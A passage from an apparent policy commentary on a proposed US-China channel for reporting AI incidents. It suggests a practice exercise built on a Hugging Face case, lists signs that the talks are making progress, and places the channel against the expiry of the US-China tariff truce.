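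Chan's starting point, the Hugging Face case, is practical because it is public and well documented. American and Chinese officials could go through it together and each write down the day they would have sent a notice, its recipient, and its contents. If one side writes "13 July" and the other writes "never", they have found a disagreement without suffering harm from it. A better result would be a written definition of an incident, a named office on each side, and a practice message answered within a few hours.

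Much of this could happen in secret, so outsiders will have to rely on indirect signs. Encouraging signs would include the two governments publishing the same text, testers and computer emergency staff attending the second session, and the same people returning for the third. Another summit at which both leaders praise human control would add little to what they have already said. The most convincing sign would be one government warning the other about a failure by one of its own companies before journalists found out.

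The tariff truce between the US and China runs until 10 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and one analyst told CNA that this has left Trump less able to deliver what he promised. If the truce lapses, the trade negotiators may stop meeting. The incident channel will be more useful if engineers in Beijing still answer messages from Washington when that happens.
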